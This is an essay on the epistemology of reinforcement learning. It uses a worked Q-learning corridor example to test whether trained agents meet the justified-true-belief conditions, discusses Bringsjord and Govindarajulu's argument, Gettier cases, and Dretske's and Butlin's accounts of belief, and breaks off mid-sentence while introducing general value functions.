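# Do reinforcement learning agents know anything? Learning, justification and the definition of knowledge as justified true belief

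## Reinforcement learning and the definition of knowledge as justified true belief

In reinforcement learning (RL), a branch of machine learning, a system tries out actions, receives numerical rewards that depend on what happens, and adjusts its later choices to collect more reward. Its builders say that it learns. Learning something ordinarily means coming to know it, and on a well-known philosophical definition, knowing something requires a justified true belief about it. If this holds for machines too, an RL agent that has learned anything must have a true belief and a justification for it. *Learning Ex Nihilo* (Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, 2019) accepts this standard and concludes that most of what AI researchers call learning "is nothing of the sort". Whether that conclusion is right about RL depends on what an agent contains after training and on what justification requires.

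### The agent, its rewards and its numbers

In an RL problem, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment responds with the next observation and a reward, which is a single number. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) describes the reward as a measurement of progress towards a goal, which can be very sparse. In its example, the Go-playing program AlphaZero gets a reward of 0 until the last move of the game, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Nobody tells the agent which of its moves were good, so it has to find out by trying them, and the reward for a good move may arrive a hundred moves later.

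In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Samuel Allen Alexander defines the loop between agent and environment as a pair of functions. The agent is a function that takes the whole history of observations, rewards and actions and gives the next action. The environment is a function that takes a history ending in an action and gives the next observation and reward. This definition includes no beliefs or reasons, so if an RL agent has any, they must come from how that particular agent works internally.

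Most agents have a policy, a value function, or both. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. The value function is its estimate of the total future reward from a situation, or from taking an action in that situation. An action that brings no immediate reward can still have a high value if it is the only way to reach a large reward later.

Q-learning, which Chris Watkins devised in 1989, is a simple method for estimating values. The agent keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s. After every step it corrects one entry:

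Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the state the agent has moved to, and max Q(s′, a′) is the highest entry in the table for any action in that state. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later reward count for less than immediate reward. The expression in brackets is the error, which is the entry's value as estimated from the latest step minus its current value. The step size α sets how much of that error the agent corrects at once. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest entry but occasionally tries another at random, because it can't correct the entry for an action it never takes.

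A small example shows how the rule works. A corridor has two cells, A and B, with a goal to the right of B. The agent starts each episode in A and can go left or right. Entering the goal brings a reward of 1 and ends the episode; every other move brings 0. In this example, γ is 0.9, α is 0.5, every entry starts at 0, and the agent happens to go right each time.

In the first episode, the move from A to B earns no reward and the table's values for B are still 0, so Q(A, right) stays at 0. The move from B into the goal earns a reward of 1, and the update raises Q(B, right) halfway to 1, giving 0.5. In the second episode, the move from A again earns no reward, but Q(B, right) is now 0.5, so the update gives Q(A, right) = 0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0) = 0.225. Both values keep rising in later episodes.

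| After episode | Q(A, right) | Q(B, right) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| in the limit | 0.9 | 1 |

The limits are the correct values. The reward is one move away from B, where it is worth its full 1, and two moves away from A, where the discount reduces it to 0.9.

The entries for going left are wrong, because they stay at 0 throughout and the agent never tries going left. Going left from B leads back to A, from which the agent can still reach the goal, so the correct value is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Q-learning has been proved to converge on the correct values, but the proof assumes that the agent keeps trying every action in every state and that its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and this agent meets neither condition.

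If the agent has come to know anything after three episodes, the obvious candidate is the proposition that going right from A leads to reward (given that it goes right again at B). The proposition is true, and the agent's behaviour now fits it because "right" has the higher entry in the table, not by chance. But all the agent retains from its training is two numbers, 0.45 and 0.875. It keeps no record of the three episodes, because each update overwrites the old number and the step that prompted the update is not stored. If someone typed the same two numbers into a fresh table, the resulting agent would behave in exactly the same way without ever having been down the corridor.

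Engineers often go further and switch the learning off. Alexander points out that after training they often publish only the trained policy, which responds to observations but has no mechanism for taking in rewards, and that they still loosely call it an RL agent. A frozen copy of the corridor table would always send the agent right from A, even after someone had moved the goal. "Does the agent know?" can therefore be a question about the system that learns or about the trained policy it produces, and the two questions may have different answers.

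### The three conditions

In RL research, Silver and colleagues define knowledge as "information that is internal to the agent", for instance in the parameters it uses to select actions or predict reward. On that definition, the corridor agent has knowledge after its first update. But the definition does not explicitly require truth or justification, so the mistaken 0 for going left from B would seem to count as knowledge too. Alexander is more cautious and at one point explains "know" as "act as if it knows".

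These definitions cause no problems in engineering. Other writers, including Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, hold machines to something closer to the philosophers' standard. *Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (2024) starts from the premise that learning is the acquisition of knowledge and that knowledge must be at least a true representation. On this premise, a machine that learns a probability has a true belief only when the number it has calculated equals the real probability. By the same test, the entry 0.45 in the corridor example is false, because the correct value is 0.9. After ten episodes the entry would be about 0.89, which is still false. This is a good reason to treat the proposition about going right, rather than the number, as what the agent might know.

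A separate literature concerns people who rely on a model's output. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), for example, examines whether a person who believes the output of a reliable model has a justified belief, and whether that belief amounts to knowledge. Even if it does, that would not settle whether the model itself knows anything, just as people learn the temperature from thermometers without concluding that thermometers know it.

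Jonathan Ichikawa and Matthias Steup set out the philosophers' definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), which has a revision from January 2026. A subject S has knowledge of a proposition P exactly when three conditions hold together:

1. P is true;
2. S believes it; and
3. S has justification for the belief.

Philosophers abbreviate the definition of knowledge as justified true belief to JTB. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu trace it back to Plato and write that nearly everyone who thought about knowledge accepted it until the 1960s. Ichikawa and Steup call that story "a bit of a convenient fiction", because the people who spelled out the definition were mostly its twentieth-century critics. The definition should therefore be judged by whether it gets cases right, and its age gives it little support.

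The definition covers propositional knowledge, which means knowing that something is the case, as when Susan knows that Alyssa is a musician. It does not cover Susan's acquaintance with Alyssa, and it does not obviously cover knowledge-how, such as Ahmed's knowledge of how to ride a bicycle. Philosophers dispute whether knowledge-how is a kind of propositional knowledge. A reinforcement learning agent's policy looks much more like Ahmed's skill than like Susan's knowledge about Alyssa, and an agent might have such a skill but fail every test for propositional knowledge.

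The truth condition means that nobody can know something false, such as that eighty-four is a prime number. Most epistemologists think people are exaggerating when they say the crowd "knew" the home team would lose a match that it won with a last-minute comeback. Whether a proposition is true depends on how things are, not on whether anyone can check. If you flip a coin and never look, it may still be true that it landed heads. In the corridor, if someone moved the goal to the left of A, the proposition about going right would become false and the agent could no longer know it, even though no number in the table had changed.

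The belief condition excludes truths that the subject has not accepted. A person may have all the evidence for a conclusion and still not draw it, in which case she doesn't know it. Belief here means outright belief, which is closer to having settled the matter than to thinking it fairly likely.

Some philosophers have criticized the belief condition, and one of their cases bears directly on machines. In 1966, Colin Radford imagined a man called Albert who takes a quiz on English history. Albert thinks he is guessing, yet he correctly answers that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 and gets most of the other questions right. Radford held that Albert knows the date, because he once learned it, but does not believe it. Some philosophers reply that Albert does believe it, tacitly, and others that he is too unsure to know it. If Radford was right, a long run of correct responses can indicate knowledge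 without belief, which would make it much easier for an RL agent to qualify as knowing something. Most epistemologists still hold that knowledge requires belief.

The justification condition is meant to exclude lucky guesses. William flips a coin, feels sure for no particular reason that it will land tails, and it does. His belief was true, but he did not know. Alexander gives a similar example for an RL agent, though he uses it only to illustrate the loop. An environment poses sums and gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. For millions of turns the agent outputs gibberish. Then, asked for 2 + 1, it outputs 3 by what Alexander calls "dumb luck". Billions of turns later it answers 6 + 3 correctly, and by then it usually gets such sums right. Hardly anyone would say that the agent knew the answer the first time. If it knows the answer at the end, something other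 than the correctness of the output must have changed, and the justification condition is the place to look for that change.

Some philosophers recognise a looser sense of "know" that requires only true belief, not justification. John Hawthorne gives the example of a teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria. The right number seems to be the number who answer "Vienna", however they came to believe it. An RL agent that has true beliefs would know things in that sense. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, like most epistemologists, use "know" in the stronger sense.

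Even all three conditions together may not be enough for knowledge. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, described two such cases. In the first, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The president of the company has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact Smith himself will get the job, and he too, without realizing it, has ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he had good grounds for it, but it is true because of the coins in his own pocket, which he never counted, and Gettier concludes that Smith does not know it.

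Almost all epistemologists now accept that cases of this kind, called Gettier cases, show that justified true belief is not sufficient for knowledge. Most still think that each condition is necessary. If they are right, an RL agent that fails any one condition does not know the thing in question. But meeting all three does not establish that an agent knows, because its success might still be due to luck, as Smith's was.

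Bringsjord and Govindarajulu don't accept the refutation. They grade knowledge on five levels, from more likely than not up to certain, and hold that people in Smith's position do know, but only at the lowest level, because the argument behind their belief supports it only that far. This saves the definition, but Gettier stipulates that Smith's evidence is strong, and a low grade doesn't change the fact that Smith's belief is true because of the coins in his own pocket, when his evidence was about another man's.

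### Three readings of "justified"

Two people can agree on all three conditions and still disagree about the corridor agent, because they mean different things by the third.

"Justified" may mean that the believer has an explicit justification, a reason they can state to others. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu require a justification to be "cogent, expressible, surveyable", and this demand is the main reason their standard is so hard for a learning machine to meet. An early version of this idea appears in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates holds that knowledge differs from merely correct opinion because "an account of the reason why" ties it down (in the translation used in *The Analysis of Knowledge*, an open textbook chapter from the Rebus Community). The corridor agent fails this test because its only outputs are "left" and "right".

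However, philosophers who put justification into the definition probably did not usually mean anything so strong. Gettier quotes Roderick Chisholm, who required that S have adequate evidence for P, and A. J. Ayer, who required that S have the right to be sure. Neither formula requires S to produce the evidence or defend the right. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ichikawa and Steup explicitly warn against the strong reading. They observe that most people know that five plus five equals ten, though they have never tried to justify the belief and would probably not know how to begin. The encyclopedia's *Notes to The Analysis of Knowledge* cites William Alston for the distinction between having a justified belief and justifying it, but also cites Robert Almeder for the opposing view.

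On a milder reading, the believer needs only to have a reason, even if she could not put it into words. This reading fits well with internalism, the view that what justifies a belief must be accessible to the believer or part of her mental life. Earl Conee and Richard Feldman, for example, hold that a belief is justified when it is the attitude that best fits the believer's evidence, and that this evidence lies in her mental states.

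A person can have a good reason to believe something without believing it for that reason. Ichikawa and Steup imagine Ingrid, who has excellent evidence that a neighbourhood is dangerous but ignores all of it, and instead infers the danger from a black cat crossing the street. Her belief is not based on her good evidence, and most philosophers take the definition of knowledge to require this relation, which they call basing.

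For the corridor agent, the difficulty is finding a reason at all. Three trips that all ended in reward would be good evidence, but the agent no longer has them, only the number 0.45. One could say that this number summarizes the evidence and that the agent goes right because of it, so the basing requirement is also met. One could equally say that the number is the supposed belief itself, and that a belief can't be its own reason. Both descriptions fit the rule and the table.

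The remaining reading is reliabilism, which holds that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. The believer need not be able to state, or even have access to, anything that supports the belief. Fred Dretske suggested that an account of knowledge based on reliability accommodates animals better, and it might accommodate machines too, provided that an update rule can count as a process that produces beliefs. In the corridor, the rule gave the agent a true proposition to act on. It would do the same in many other corridors, as long as the agent tried both directions often enough and the goal stayed in place.

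## The argument that learning machines do not know

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu first set their high standard for learning in an argument about mathematics. In *Do Machine-Learning Machines Learn?* (2018), they joined Shreya Banerjee and John Hummel in arguing that these machines do not learn.

Their example is a homework scene, which the technology magazine Information Age quoted when it covered the paper. A student comes home and tells a parent that she has learned the factorial function, n!, which multiplies together the whole numbers from 1 to n. The parent asks whether she really has, and tests her. The authors hold that teachers have tested mathematical learning in this way since Euclid, and they turn the tests into a definition of what they call real learning. As Kodelja (2019), in *Is Machine Learning Real Learning?*, quotes it, the definition concerns functions from whole numbers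 to whole numbers. An agent has really learned such a function f only if it meets three conditions:

- (c1) it understands the formal definition of f;
- (c2) it can produce f(x) for every whole number x; and
- (c3) it can produce a proof that those answers are correct.

A student who has learned n! knows that 0! is 1 and that n! is n × (n − 1)!. She can work out that 5! is 120, and she can prove it by applying the definition until only a multiplication is left. Condition c2 must mean that she has a method that would work for any number, given enough time and paper, because she couldn't actually write down every answer. The factorial of a trillion has more than ten trillion digits. The definition gives her such a method, but a stock of worked examples up to 20! would not.

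The word "understands" in c1 doesn't exclude machines from the start, though it may seem to, because Bringsjord and his three co-authors replace understanding with performance on tests. A machine that answered the questions and supplied the proofs would pass, whatever was going on inside it. Bringsjord has long defended John Searle's Chinese Room argument, which is meant to show that computers can't understand anything, but he and his co-authors don't rely on it here.

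The argument combines a reductio, which assumes the opposite of its conclusion and derives a contradiction, with a proof by cases, which divides up the possibilities and reaches the same result in each. To see how the two can fit together, suppose that a neural network trained on examples of n! has really learned the function. If some of its outputs are wrong, it fails c2. If none are, it still fails c3, because training only adjusted its internal numbers until its outputs matched the examples, which doesn't produce a proof. In both cases, the network fails a condition that it was assumed to meet.

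The paper treats c1 to c3 only as necessary conditions, so one failure is enough. In practice c3 excludes the most. In 1996 Richard Lathrop described a scheme by which a machine might learn functions that no computer can compute. The paper replies that his scheme only approximates real learning and gives no proof that the machine has learned anything.

### Why the authors think it covers reinforcement learning

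The 2018 proof starts from neural networks, but the authors think it loses no generality by doing so. Every mathematical model of learning they know of treats what is learned as a function on whole numbers, and they regard all of computer science as the study of such functions. They also describe their proof as a method that works on other kinds of learning. Applied to Bayesian learning, in which a system revises probabilities as evidence comes in, it leads to the same conclusion. To check that they had missed nothing, they went through standard AI textbooks. They write that "there isn't a scintilla of overlap" between one textbook's chapter on neural networks and real learning, in a passage that Information Age quotes.

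The paper abbreviates real learning to "RL", and a note warns readers not to confuse this with reinforcement learning, in which, it adds, real learning doesn't happen.

The corridor agent can be used to check that claim. If cells A and B are numbered 0 and 1, and the actions left and right are also numbered 0 and 1, the best policy is a function that gives 1 for both inputs. After a few episodes, the higher entry in each cell is the one for going right, so the agent produces the correct output whenever it follows its table. This meets c2 because there are only two inputs. But the agent's entry for going right from A never quite reaches 0.9, so under a strict reading of c2 it never learns the value function. It fails c1 and c3 for both functions, because it has no definition of "best policy" or "value" and can output only "left" and "right".

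The standard excludes much more than machines. Kodelja lists other kinds of learning that psychologists study and the authors also reject, including conditioning, learning by observing others and statistical learning. Conditioning with rewards is the closest psychological counterpart to reinforcement learning, and the authors judge whatever knowledge it produces to be "light years short" of real knowledge. They make an exception for Jean Piaget's account of how people develop the ability to reason logically.

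### The general version

*Learning Ex Nihilo* extends the argument from functions to propositions. The short version is from 2019, and Bringsjord and Govindarajulu published a longer one with John Licato and Michael Giancola in 2020. Both versions require knowledge with a justification that is cogent, expressible and surveyable. A justification is surveyable if someone can go through all of it and check it.

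Applied to the corridor agent after three episodes, the argument runs as follows:

1. If the agent has learned that going right from A leads to reward, it knows that going right from A leads to reward.
2. If it knows this, then the proposition is true, the agent believes it, and the agent has a justification for believing it.
3. An agent has a justification for a belief only if it can state a cogent argument for the belief that others can check.
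4. The corridor agent cannot state an argument for anything.
5. So it has no justification for believing that going right from A leads to reward (from 3 and 4).
6. So it does not know that going right from A leads to reward (from 2 and 5).
7. So it has not learned this (from 1 and 6).

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects line 7 has to reject one of the first four lines. Line 4 is plainly true of this agent, though not of every system trained partly by reinforcement learning, since some now produce proofs that a computer can check. Line 2 requires only that the three conditions be necessary for knowledge, so it can be true even if Gettier was right that they are not sufficient. The argument also doesn't depend on denying that the agent has beliefs. This leaves lines 1 and 3 to dispute.

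### From proofs to arguments

Condition c3 requires a proof, which is reasonable in mathematics and even in the corridor, as long as the learner has a map. With one reward and a discount, the best route is the shortest. The goal is one move to the right from B, and the shortest route from A is two moves to the right. So going right is best in both cells.

But the agent has no map, so it finds out where the goal is by reaching it. No number of arrivals proves that the goal will be in the same place next time. The same is true for a person walking the corridor, so if empirical learning required proof, people could not learn their way around either.

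The 2018 paper defined real learning for the formal sciences. In the longer *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu ask the learner to "prove or at least justify by rigorous argumentation" its answers. They give the example of a man who looks out of his window and sees someone in a FedEx cap walking towards the house with a small white box. They say he has learned that a delivery is on its way. He can't prove it, because it might be Halloween or the visitor might be a burglar in disguise, but they think a fairly strong argument is enough. They also think a person can know that a particular ticket in a lottery of a quadrillion tickets will lose, which the philosopher David Lewis denied.

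If that is enough, there is a decent argument about the corridor too. Every trip that went right from both cells has ended in reward, and nothing suggests that the corridor is changing, so the next such trip will probably end in reward as well. Herman, a character in the paper, reasons in the same way. Lying beside a campfire in the Adirondacks, he works out that the lights crossing the sky are satellites, then infers that there must be many of them because the place he is watching from is probably like other places. The paper counts this as knowledge. Its objection to the corridor agent must therefore be that the agent doesn't possess the argument, not that the evidence falls short of proof. That objection concerns line 3.

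The 2018 authors relax the standard further for creative writing. In a passage that Information Age reproduces, they say that a learner must read good writers and must also "generate stories, over and over, and learn from the reaction". They call this real learning and say that machines don't do it. Nobody can prove that a story is good, so c3 has no obvious place here. Producing something, getting a reaction and trying again is also very close to what a reinforcement learning agent does. They also excluded machines because, they said, reading and understanding literary prose was beyond "current and foreseeable AI". Language models have since made that a weak basis for their case.

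### Whether a justification has to be stated

Most philosophers who included justification in the definition of knowledge didn't require the believer to state it, so line 3 needs its own argument. In *Learning Ex Nihilo*, Bringsjord and Govindarajulu don't give one and say only that their standards for learning are very high. The closest thing to an argument is the 2018 paper's appeal to schools. Calculus textbooks check that students have learned something by asking them to prove things, for instance that 4x − 5 approaches 7 as x approaches 3. The paper also objects to letting a field as young as machine learning "trample ordinary language and ordinary meaning".

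School practice doesn't support a claim this strong. A teacher asks for a proof because a student may have guessed the right answer or copied it, and a proof is good evidence that she didn't. It doesn't follow that learning consists in being able to give the proof. If the teacher had other good evidence, such as hundreds of correct answers to new questions, he might reasonably not ask for a proof. Ordinary language doesn't clearly support the claim either. People say that a pupil has learned her times tables without asking whether she can prove that seven eights are fifty-six.

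The formal system in the 2020 paper doesn't consistently apply the requirement. The system, which the paper calls a cognitive calculus, is a logic with symbols for believing, knowing and perceiving. One of its rules takes an agent directly from perceiving something to knowing it. Someone who sees a book on her desk knows that there is a book there, and she needs no further premises. Yet an appendix to the paper defines knowledge as belief held "on the strength of a proof or argument". The rule and the definition are compatible only if the step from seeing to knowing is itself an argument. In that case, the perceiver never has to formulate the argument, so being unable to state an argument is not a sufficient reason to deny that someone knows.

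"Expressible" is also ambiguous about who has to do the expressing. The paper calls Roderick Chisholm's view internalist and its own externalist, because it locates justification in formal structures and methods. But an engineer with a log of the three trips could write out a good formal argument about the corridor. If that counted as the agent's justification, line 5 would be false. To exclude the agent, the paper has to require that the agent itself have the argument and be able to produce it, which is at least as demanding as what internalists require.

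Line 3 still has some merit. The corridor agent has a mistaken 0 for going left from B because it never tried that move. The entry would also be 0 if the agent had tried the move many times and never received a reward. An agent that could give its reasons would reveal which of these had happened. The plain corridor agent therefore lacks something that matters for knowledge, which is any indication of how well supported each entry is. It could have that without stating arguments. A second table that counted how often the agent had tried each move would be a start.

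Kim and Kang (2024), in *A Theory of Machine Learning*, propose a standard in roughly this middle position. They say a machine learns a function when it succeeds in computing it, which requires the machine to be correct most of the time and "self-assured" that it is. They don't require a proof. A machine that reads the time from a clock stopped at two will be correct if it happens to do so at two o'clock, but it hasn't learned what time it is. A machine that is correct most of the time but has no assurance of it hasn't learned the function either.

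By this standard, the corridor agent does well on correctness, at least about which way to go, but badly on assurance, since nothing in its table represents how reliable an entry is. It is hard to say exactly what would fix this, because Kim and Kang give precise conditions for "success" only in the learning of probabilities and otherwise leave it informal. Still, their theory is a worked example of a demanding account of machine learning that does not require c3.

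### Whether learning has to end in knowledge

Bringsjord and Govindarajulu come closest to defending line 1 when they answer a critic who says that their own method is only reasoning, not learning. They reply that any process that gives an agent genuine knowledge deserves to be called learning, and add that most people would probably find it odd to speak of machine learning that produced no knowledge. The first point makes gaining knowledge sufficient for learning, but line 1 makes it necessary, and they support that only with the remark about oddness.

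There are ordinary counterexamples. Medical students once learned that stress causes stomach ulcers, but they didn't come to know it, because most ulcers have other causes. Israel Scheffler, a philosopher of education whom Kodelja discusses, concluded that learning that something is so involves coming to believe it, but amounts to knowing it only if the belief is true and, for knowledge in the strong sense, the learner has adequate evidence. Someone who takes Scheffler's view could accept everything down to line 6 and still reject line 7. They would agree that the agent doesn't know that going right leads to reward, but they wouldn't conclude from this that it hasn't learned it.

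Line 1 is also only about learning that something is the case, not learning how to do something. The paper allows that machine learning can be seen as producing knowledge-how.

In slides for a 2020 conference talk, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and their co-authors set out the four steps that led to their definition, and these steps explain why its result is so sweeping. They begin from the gap between human and animal thinking. Next they exclude every form of learning that relies only on capacities that animals have. They then narrow what is left to reasoning and communication powerful enough to deal with bodies of stated information and sophisticated language. Finally, they define real learning as acquiring genuine knowledge by those means.

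The second step of the argument rules out learning from rewards because animals learn that way, without examining what a trained agent contains. The 2018 paper rightly points out that it would beg the question to say that machine learning is learning because of its name. Defining real learning as learning by human-level reasoning risks begging the question in the other direction. If "real learning" is just a label for that kind of learning, the conclusion is true of the corridor agent and nobody in reinforcement learning needs to dispute it. Kodelja makes the related point that a process can fall short of this standard and still be learning.

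### The graded answer to Gettier

The argument against machine learning doesn't depend on Gettier being wrong, but the paper's positive proposal does. The proposal is to build machines that acquire knowledge by acquiring justified true beliefs, and if justified true belief isn't sufficient for knowledge, such a machine might still know nothing.

They discuss the second of Gettier's two cases, in which Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford. Jones has owned one for as long as Smith can remember, and has just offered him a lift in one. Smith has no idea where his friend Brown is, but he validly infers that either Jones owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona. In fact Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown, by coincidence, is in Barcelona. Smith's belief is true and justified, but it seems clear that he doesn't know it.

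Bringsjord and Govindarajulu give the same answer here as for the man with the coins, that he does know it, but only at a low level. The 2020 version expands their scale from five levels to six:

| Level | Meaning in the 2020 version |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | certain |
| 5 | evident (believed on the basis of direct perception) |
| 4 | overwhelmingly likely, or beyond reasonable doubt |
| 3 | very likely |
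| 2 | likely |
| 1 | more likely than not |

It isn't clear where Smith belongs on this scale. The 2020 paper puts his knowledge at level 1 in its discussion of Gettier, but at level 2 in a later reply to an objection, where it says there is no space to give the reasons. The 2019 version has the same discrepancy.

Settling on a number would not remove the element of luck. Another Smith could have exactly the same evidence and a friend Jones who really does own the Ford. Because the two men have the same argument, they would have the same level of knowledge on the scale, even though only the first man's belief is true by coincidence.

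The grading also fits poorly with line 3. On this grading, Smith has some knowledge because he has an argument, although he was misled about the Ford and was right only by chance, while an agent that reliably finds its way through thousands of corridors has none because it has no argument. Philosophers wanted a justification condition largely to exclude lucky guesses, so the grading seems to rank Smith and the agent in the wrong order.

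### Learning by reasoning instead

The proposed alternative is learning *ex nihilo*, "from nothing". The name is an exaggeration, as its proponents more or less admit, because the learner starts with plenty of prior knowledge, though it doesn't need a large dataset. It picks something it is interested in, asks a question about it, searches for a proof or argument that answers the question, and so learns the answer. The answer is the last line of the argument, so the justification doesn't have to be added afterwards.

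A program called ShadowReasoner searches for a proof. Existing theorem provers are good at first-order logic, which deals with objects, their properties and the relations between them. They have trouble with statements such as "Robert believes that his host is wealthy", which can be true whether or not the host is wealthy. ShadowReasoner replaces each such statement with a single symbol and passes the result to an ordinary prover. If the prover finds no proof, ShadowReasoner uses its rules about belief and knowledge to derive further statements and tries again. It stops when it has a proof or can derive nothing new.

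In a demonstration by Bringsjord and Govindarajulu, Robert is a guest at a dinner party in a mansion, and a server pours him a drink and says that it is his aperitif. The researchers gave the program three facts: Robert has the drink, the server points to it, and the server utters "aperitif". They also gave it two general rules, one of which is that if someone points to a thing and utters a phrase, the phrase is the thing's name. The program took about a tenth of a millisecond to prove that Robert has an aperitif. A second set of proofs, about what Robert and his host believe about each other's beliefs, took about 0.9 seconds.

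Anyone can read these proofs and check each step, which is not possible with a table of values. But the conclusions depend on the premises, which the program did not learn. The rule about pointing is false as it stands, since a server who points to a glass and says "careful" has not named it. The second demonstration assumes, as common knowledge, that anyone who displays wealth is wealthy. In the calculus used here, whatever is common knowledge is true. This implies that Robert's hosts are wealthy, although in the story they may not be.

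The 2019 version includes a similar objection, from someone who asks why the program's conclusions should be true at all. Bringsjord and Govindarajulu answer by separating the agent from the system that models it, and they treat what the system knows as the truth. On their account, the agent knows a proposition if the agent believes it and knows that some argument for it exists, and the system also knows the proposition. This leaves open how the system came to know it. The requirement on the agent is also weaker than line 3's, because a person can know that an argument exists without being able to state it. Most people who know that Fermat's last theorem has a proof couldn't state the proof.

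A reasoner in the corridor would face the same problem as the Q-learning agent, since someone would have to tell it where the goal is or it would have to go and look. The authors allow for the second option, because their learner can reason from what it perceives and its arguments can be inductive. It could go right three times, record the three rewards, and infer that going right leads to reward. Unlike the Q-learning agent, it would then have a reason that it could state and others could check. But its evidence would come from the same three trips, and recording them would not make that evidence any stronger.

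## Whether a trained agent has beliefs that can be true

A justification has to justify some belief. If the corridor agent believes nothing, it knows nothing, whether or not it can state its reasons. Knowledge also requires truth, and a number in a table can be true or false only if it represents something.

Philosophers disagree about what makes an internal state a belief. Most accounts require that the state help to guide behaviour and have content that can be false. For example, someone may walk to a shop because she believes it is open, and find it shut. Some philosophers also require language and concepts, which would rule out the corridor agent.

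### Dretske's account and the corridor

Fred Dretske developed a theory of belief that does without language, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies it to machine learning. On this theory, a belief governs a system's behaviour under the following conditions:

- the system has internal states of some type R that go along with a feature E of its environment;
- it learns to behave in a certain way when it is in an R-state; and
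- it learns this partly because R-states go along with E.

Butlin gives the example of a bird that pecks at a red pellet, likes the taste, and learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system correlated with red pellets from the start, and because of that correlation, the state now also causes pecking. On Dretske's account, a bird in this state believes that there are red pellets in front of it. If a red bead causes the same state, the bird's belief is false.

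The corridor agent seems to qualify. In cell A, it receives an observation that identifies A, and its internal record of that observation can serve as R. It learns to go right when it has this record because the record correlates with being in A. But this gives the agent only the belief that it is in A. The candidate for knowledge was that going right from A leads to reward, and on Dretske's account that looks like part of the learned link between belief and behaviour rather than a belief.

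One could instead treat the table entry as the R-state, since it comes to correlate with how much reward is available. Then the second condition fails, because the agent never learned to take the action with the highest entry; its programmer wrote that rule. Daniel Dennett objected to Dretske that it isn't clear why learning has to link the state to the action, when evolution or design could do it. If Dennett is right, the entry may be a belief, but so may a thermostat's internal state that correlates with low temperature, because its builder linked that state to the heating.

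Even with the learning requirement, the conditions are easy to meet. Butlin points out that AlexNet, a neural network that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories, meets them. Some of its internal patterns correlate with pictures of pandas, for example, and training links those patterns to the output "panda" because of that correlation. AlexNet learned from correctly labelled examples (supervised learning), and Butlin doesn't think it pursues any goal.

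Butlin therefore adds a condition for being an agent. The learning process must be sensitive to instrumental value, which means using information about how outputs affect later inputs to do well over a whole episode. Q-learning meets this condition, since the corridor agent learns to move from A to B only because B's entry has already risen. AlexNet does not, because its answer about one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

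This is a good reason to call RL systems agents, but it doesn't show that they have more beliefs than AlexNet, since both have beliefs on Dretske's conditions. Butlin's addition matters because a belief is supposed to guide action, and it explains why the corridor agent's moves are actions while AlexNet's labels are not.

Butlin's theory, like Dretske's, depends on history. A policy frozen after training still belongs to an agent because the right kind of learning produced it, but a network trained by supervised learning to copy the same moves is not an agent. By this standard, a new table with the trained agent's numbers typed into it would not at first be an agent either. Butlin accepts the parallel result for "swampman", an imaginary replica of an adult human formed by chance in a swamp. Anyone who finds this hard to accept has a reason to judge a state by what it does now rather than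 how it arose.

### Belief or disposition?

Suppose the agent has trained long enough for Q(A, right) to be about 0.9. It may believe that going right leads to a reward worth 0.9, or it may simply be disposed to go right.

Q-learning is model-free, meaning that the agent learns what to do without learning a separate model of how the environment responds to its actions. Ashton and Franklin (2025), in *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, say that a trained agent of this kind just looks up its next action, without reflection. They still argue that it can act intentionally, since people act intentionally out of habit, and they quote the philosopher Donald Davidson's remark that intentional action doesn't always involve deliberation. They may be right, but their argument doesn't show that the agent has beliefs. One legal definition of intention that they discuss requires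 the agent to believe that the act might bring about the outcome, and to act because of that belief, so under that definition we would have to establish that the agent has beliefs before crediting it with intentions.

A better test is whether the state can combine with different aims. Someone who believes that a café is on the right will go right if she wants coffee and left if she wants to avoid a colleague who works there. Now suppose the reward for entering the corridor's goal changes to −1. With the step size of 0.5, one arrival cuts Q(B, right) from 1 to 0. But Q(A, right) is still 0.9, so in the next episode the agent sets off to the right as before. The 0.9 combines the corridor's layout with the value of reaching the end, and the table has no separate record of the layout that would stay the same if the reward changed.

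Some RL agents do keep such a record. Butlin describes R-Max, an algorithm with one table for the state that each action leads to and another for the reward in each state. It chooses actions by calculating several moves ahead. In the corridor, its first table would record that going right from A leads to B and that going right from B leads to the goal. Once the agent had corrected the reward for the goal to −1, its next calculation would use the same record of the layout to keep it away from the goal. This record is much more like a belief that going right from A leads to B.

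The corridor agent's 0.9 is still more than a mere disposition to act. An agent that stored only "right in A, right in B" would make the same moves, but it would have no value that could be too high or too low. The sizes of the entries also affect learning. In the second episode, Q(A, right) rose to 0.225 because Q(B, right) was 0.5. If Q(B, right) had been 0.8, Q(A, right) would have risen to 0.36.

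This second role disappears when engineers switch the learning off. Only the order of the entries then matters, so replacing 0.9 with 0.2 would not change any of the agent's moves if the order stayed the same. There is therefore less reason to say that the frozen agent believes anything about reward than that the learning agent does, even if Butlin is right that both are agents.

### Predictions and the returns that test them

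RL researchers have a more general version of the value function that predicts signals other than reward. Kearney and Pilarski (2019), in *When is a Prediction Knowledge?*, discuss this general value function as a possible basis for a theory of what machines know. It starts with a question, which has three parts: a signal C to predict, a discount γ that can vary from state to state, and a policy π that the prediction assumes. The quantity in question is the return, the discounted total of the signal from time t onwards:

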